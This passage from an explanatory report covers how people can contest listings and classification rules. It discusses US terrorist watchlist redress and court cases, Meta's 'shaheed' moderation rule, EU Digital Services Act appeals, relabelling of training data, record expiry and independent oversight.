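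If the problem involves the watchlist, the application goes to the redress office of the Threat Screening Center. The office consults the agencies that hold the information about the person. The center can then leave the record alone, correct it, move the person to a less restrictive part of the list or remove them. The applicant then receives a letter, which may state that the government has made the necessary changes. It may also contain a seven-digit number to enter when booking flights, so that screeners stop confusing the applicant with somebody on the list.

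GAO describes three ways a person can be listed in error. The information against them may be false, an innocent traveller's details may have got into a suspect's record, or circumstances may have changed, as when someone breaks off contact with a suspect. All three concern facts about the person. A suspect's wife, listed under the family exception described earlier, could report that she has divorced him, but the programme has no means of considering whether wives should be listed at all.

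US persons sent the programme about 20,000 inquiries between December 2021 and September 2023. Only 289 of them, or 1.5%, involved the watchlist.

| Outcome | Inquiries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the person's status | 171 | 59% |
| Removed from the watchlist | 88 | 31% |
| Never on it, but mistaken for someone who was | 21 | 7% |
| Moved to a less restrictive part of the list | 9 | 3% |

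Of these applicants, 268 were on the list, and the government removed 88 of them, about a third. That is a high rate for a list that agencies are supposed to keep accurate, although some of the 88 may have belonged there when an agency nominated them.

In 2022, only 9 of 370 people who complained of being on the watchlist were on it, which gives a different impression from GAO's count. The two counts probably measure different things. GAO counted every inquiry that turned out to involve the list, whatever the complaint was, while the smaller figure may cover only people who named the watchlist themselves. If so, most people who suspect they are on the list are wrong, and many of the people who are on it have no suspicion of it.

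US persons denied boarding because they are on the No Fly List have a fuller procedure. They can ask the government to confirm their status and, where possible, give its reasons, then submit evidence in reply. If they appeal, the head of the TSA makes the final decision. Nine people asked for this information in the period GAO studied. By the end of that period, the government had moved one to a less restrictive list and was still considering the other eight. One person appealed and stayed on the list.

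Other routes rarely help. Constituents' inquiries to members of Congress generally go through the same redress process. The officials GAO interviewed said that freedom of information requests and complaints to inspectors general generally neither reveal nor change a person's status.

### The privacy board's recommendations

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also examined redress for people on the watchlist in its January 2025 report. According to Just Security, the board recommended that the government tell Americans they are on the Selectee List if officers have repeatedly sent them for extra airport screening and they have filed a complaint. It also recommended that the government consider letting lawyers with security clearances see the classified evidence against their clients. The board found that agencies gave new information priority over checking what they already had,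 so it recommended that they adopt a consistent method for reviewing old records.

Beth Williams, a Republican member of the board, dissented on notifying people that they are on the list. According to GAO, the government usually argues against notice because people who learn they are listed may work out how an agency found them, change their behaviour or destroy evidence. If only 9 of 370 people who complained of being listed were right, even someone whom officers stop at every airport can't be sure of being on the list, and official confirmation would tell a real suspect something new. The argument is less convincing for somebody whom an agency listed years ago and no longer investigates.

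Notice would mainly help people correct their own records. It could also help people challenge the rule, because a man who learns that he is listed because of his brother can ask why brothers count. The board's public recommendations did little to reopen the criteria. Just Security objects that officials may still rely partly on a person's religion or national origin, as long as it is not the sole reason for the nomination, and that the board did not press the agencies to measure whether the list is useful. The agencies prevented the board from publishing some of its findings, and it may have gone further in the more detailed recommendations it gave them privately.

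### What the courts have decided

A court, unlike a redress office, can strike down a rule. In *Elhady v. Kable*, a group of US citizens argued that the government had put them on the watchlist without telling them or giving them a real chance to answer the evidence. A federal judge in Virginia agreed in 2019. The Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit reversed in March 2021, holding that the plaintiffs' delays and searches were not serious enough for the Constitution to require more procedure. Two other federal appeals courts had already upheld the watchlist (Halliday and Hanna 2021). Winning would have given the plaintiffs a better chance to show that they did not meet the criteria, but the criteria might well have stayed the same.

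Suing can get a person off the list without a court ruling. According to GAO, when someone who has applied for redress also sues, the screening center gives the relevant agencies 10 days to send any information that might affect the person's status. Removal can be good for the plaintiff, but the government may then argue that the court has nothing left to decide.

In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court limited the government's argument that removing someone from the No Fly List ends their lawsuit. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, alleged that FBI agents had questioned him about his mosque in Oregon and offered to take him off the list if he became an informant. The government removed him in 2016, while his lawsuit was under way, and later declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The court held unanimously that the case could continue, because the declaration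 did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things in future, such as attending a particular mosque. It did not decide whether the government had been entitled to list him.

Later cases have also addressed who may sue and where. In August 2025, the Fourth Circuit (2025) revived a claim by Saadiq Long, a truck driver, because the TSA had allegedly used the watchlist to refuse him credentials relevant to his work. It left the trial court to decide whether his claim was legally valid. In April 2026, the D.C. Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal of a challenge by a man named Khalid, who was on both the watchlist and the No Fly List. Removing him from the watchlist would automatically have removed him from the No Fly List too, and only an appeals court can overturn a No Fly order.

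The case that comes closest to challenging the people who write the criteria is *Jardaneh v. Bondi*, which began in 2018 and was titled *El Ali v. Barr* in 2020. *El Ali et al v. Barr et al* (Xinis, 2020) describes the plaintiffs as 37 US citizens and two legal residents who claim that the watchlists impair or prevent their travel. They sued, among others, members of the Watchlisting Advisory Council, the group of agencies that drafts the rules. In *Defendants’ Omnibus Motion to Dismiss*, the government asks the court to dismiss every claim against the council for lack of jurisdiction. The plaintiffs also claim unequal treatment, and the government replies that they have shown neither discrimination nor a disproportionate effect. *El Ali v. Barr (Jardaneh v. Barr)*, a case summary by Gripp and Sinclair (2021) that Sinclair updated in 2026, reports that both sides have asked for judgment without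 a trial and that the case was ongoing in mid-April 2026.

None of these rulings decided whether a suspect's relatives or associates belong on the list. The Ninth Circuit did consider the No Fly List's criteria in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), and held that they were not unconstitutionally vague as applied to the plaintiffs' own conduct. But a vagueness claim is about whether people can understand a rule, and a clear rule can still cover too many people.

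### Meta's rule on the word "shaheed"

One definition that has been reviewed is Meta's definition of praise in content moderation. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bans praise of people on its list of dangerous individuals. It used to count as praise any reference to one of them as "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr". Meta was removing more posts because of this word than because of any other word or phrase.

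Suppose a journalist used the word in a post reporting on a militant's funeral, and Meta deleted the post. The journalist's real complaint would have been about the rule, which covered the word whatever the journalist meant by it. An appeal arguing that the post broke no rule would therefore have failed.

In 2023 Meta asked its Oversight Board, an independent body that it funds to review its moderation, for advice on Meta's rule against calling a listed person "shaheed". In an opinion published in March 2024, the board found that the word has several meanings and that people also use it for victims of crimes and accidents. The board recommended that Meta stop treating the word alone as a violation and remove such posts only if they break another rule or contain one of three signs of violence: an image of a weapon, a statement of intent or encouragement to use or carry one, or a reference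 to an attack that Meta has designated as terrorist or similarly violent.

Meta accepted the main change in July 2024, saying its initial tests suggested the narrower rule would still catch the most harmful posts without restricting speech disproportionately. This was the company's own assessment, and it is less informative than a measurement after the change would be. A fall in removals would show only that the class had become smaller, which follows from the new definition. To find out whether the definition had improved, Meta would need Arabic-speaking reviewers to sample the posts that the old rule would have removed and count how many glorify violence.

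Meta had given the board authority to advise on policy as well as on individual posts, so the board could consider the rule and look at every use of the word together. But its policy advice does not bind Meta, and Meta chooses the question in this procedure. The board can also recommend a policy change when it decides an individual appeal, so one user's complaint can sometimes lead to a review of the rule.

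### Appeals under the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users a right to complain whether or not a company invites complaints. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account normally has to send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, and the law or term of service the user broke. Platforms also send these statements to a public database, which contains billions of them.

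The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the handling of complaints, and the platform cannot leave the decision entirely to software. The smallest companies are exempt.

A user can also take the dispute to an outside body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases, and charges the user little or nothing. Its decision does not bind the platform. The European Commission reported that in the first half of 2025 these bodies overturned the platform's decision in about half of the cases they closed. People with strong cases are more likely to pursue them this far, so that figure can't be used as the error rate for all of the platforms' decisions.

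The statement of reasons is the most useful part for someone who objects to a definition, because it identifies the rule. A comedian who learns that a platform removed a post under its ban on threats can at least argue about whether jokes should count as threats. Complaint handlers mostly decide whether the post broke the platform's terms, but the Act also requires platforms to apply those terms with due regard to users' fundamental rights. This gives the comedian some grounds to argue that the rule itself goes too far.

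The Act deals with definitions more directly through its rules for the largest platforms. At least once a year, these platforms must assess whether their systems threaten freedom of expression and other rights. They must reduce the risks they find, if necessary by changing their terms, and independent auditors check whether they have complied. Through this process, a platform could discover that its definition of a threat leads it to remove too much comedy, even if no comedian had won an appeal. But a user has no right to make the platform examine a particular definition, and the platform chooses and pays the audit firm.

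### Scheduled relabelling and old records

A scheduled review does not depend on anyone knowing they have been flagged. Once a year, the airport could give new labellers a fixed sample of old posts, with the old labels hidden, and ask them to apply the current guideline. If the guideline has not changed but the new labellers mark more jokes as threats, labelling standards have probably drifted. The airport could also ask a second group to label the same posts under a proposed guideline, to see how many decisions would change before adopting it.

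Changing the guideline has little immediate effect if the old labels stay in the training data. Suppose the airport's archive contains 300 jokes labelled as threats, and the airport then decides jokes are negative and adds 100 new ones with the correct label. Three quarters of the jokes in the data are still labelled positive, so an unmistakable joke scores 75%. If the airport flags every post scoring at least 1%, it would need more than 29,700 correctly labelled jokes before it stopped flagging such jokes. Relabelling the original 300 would be much quicker, if somebody had recorded which of the old positives were jokes.

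The same problem affects people who are already on a list. Someone listed under the watchlist's old "related to" wording benefits from the current standard, which appears narrower, only if an official rechecks their record against it. GAO's recommendations suggest that agencies have not made such reviews routine. GAO advised the National Counterterrorism Center to start reviewing its nominations of US persons every year, and the screening center to monitor whether it was keeping to its own schedule for reviewing them. These were among 24 recommendations on nominations and redress that GAO made to seven agencies in March 2025, of which the agencies had completed one by August.

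### Expiry dates

A record with an expiry date comes off the list unless an official renews it and gives a reason, so forgotten records don't stay on by default. The 2013 watchlist manual had a limited version of this rule, under which suspects' children were supposed to come off the list at 21.

The main objection to having listings expire unless renewed is that a dangerous person could drop off the list because an office was short of staff. If each of the roughly 1.1 million people on the watchlist came up for renewal every five years, officials would also have to consider about 220,000 records a year, or 600 a day, and might begin to renew them automatically. Reviewing the fewer than 6,000 US persons on the list every year would take about 16 decisions a day. An agency could start with them, or with people it has listed only because of a relationship, for whom the evidence of danger is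 weakest.

Expiry dates also need checking. California's gang database was supposed to delete a record after five years without new information, but the state's auditor found more than 600 people whose deletion dates were past that limit, many by over a century.

### Independent audit and the board with one member

Auditors usually test whether an organisation has followed its own rules. California's auditor, for example, checked whether the evidence supported each entry in a gang database. To review a definition, auditors need permission to ask whether the rule serves its purpose, and enough job security to report that it doesn't.

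The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had a broad mandate of this kind, but its members did not have secure tenure. In January 2025, days after the board published its watchlist report, the White House told its three Democratic members to resign or face dismissal, and then fired them. This left Williams as the only member, and The Record reported that the board needed at least three to finalise policy recommendations or start new inquiries.

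The board kept working under a policy it had adopted the previous October. The policy lets staff investigate, report and make recommendations even when the board has only one member, according to a summary by ISOC Live (2025) of a speech Williams gave in February 2025. In April 2026 the board issued a report on Section 702, a surveillance law. A critic quoted by Nextgov said the report came from a body that was no longer independent or multi-member. PCLOB's *Events and Press* page also lists a report on how the FBI reviews and ranks domestic terrorism threats. That report concluded that the process lacked rigour and clarity and had little influence on where the FBI put its resources.

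That is substantive criticism of how an agency classifies threats, so the board still has some use. But one person now decides what it examines, and no colleague can write a dissent like the one Williams wrote on notice. Just Security argues that the risk of dismissal will also put pressure on every future member.

### Telling Congress when the rules change

Congress recently gave itself a way to follow changes to the watchlist criteria. Representative Joaquin Castro of Texas introduced H.R. 6563, the *Terrorist Watchlist Modification Review Act* (2025), in the House on December 10, 2025. Its two main provisions became law on December 18, in the same words, as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), although PolicySoup's page on the bill still lists it as being in committee.

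The FBI director must now notify several congressional committees of any material change to watchlist policy, including the rules for adding and removing people, within 30 days after the change takes effect. The same requirement applies to a separate watchlist for transnational organised crime. If one of the committees asks for the current guidance, the director must provide all of it within 30 days. Members of Congress can read the full class definition, most of which the public cannot see.

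The law also requires three annual reports, the first due by January 31, 2026. Each must give the total number of people on the terrorist watchlist at the start and end of the year, and the number of US persons on the No Fly List, on the Selectee List and among the exceptions to the reasonable suspicion standard. It must also break down the US persons by the organisation they are suspected of belonging to and the agency that nominated them. These reports are close to the report on flags by category proposed in the previous section, but they give no such breakdown for foreigners, who make up more than 99% of the list.

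Congress will hear about a new rule only after officials have begun to apply it, and the law does not define a "material" change. The government could widen the class by designating another cartel as a terrorist organisation, without altering any watchlist policy. The annual report might show the effect, but only for US persons, and possibly not until the following January. The law also does not require the FBI to publish any of this, so anyone who objects to the definition still depends on a member of Congress to raise the objection.
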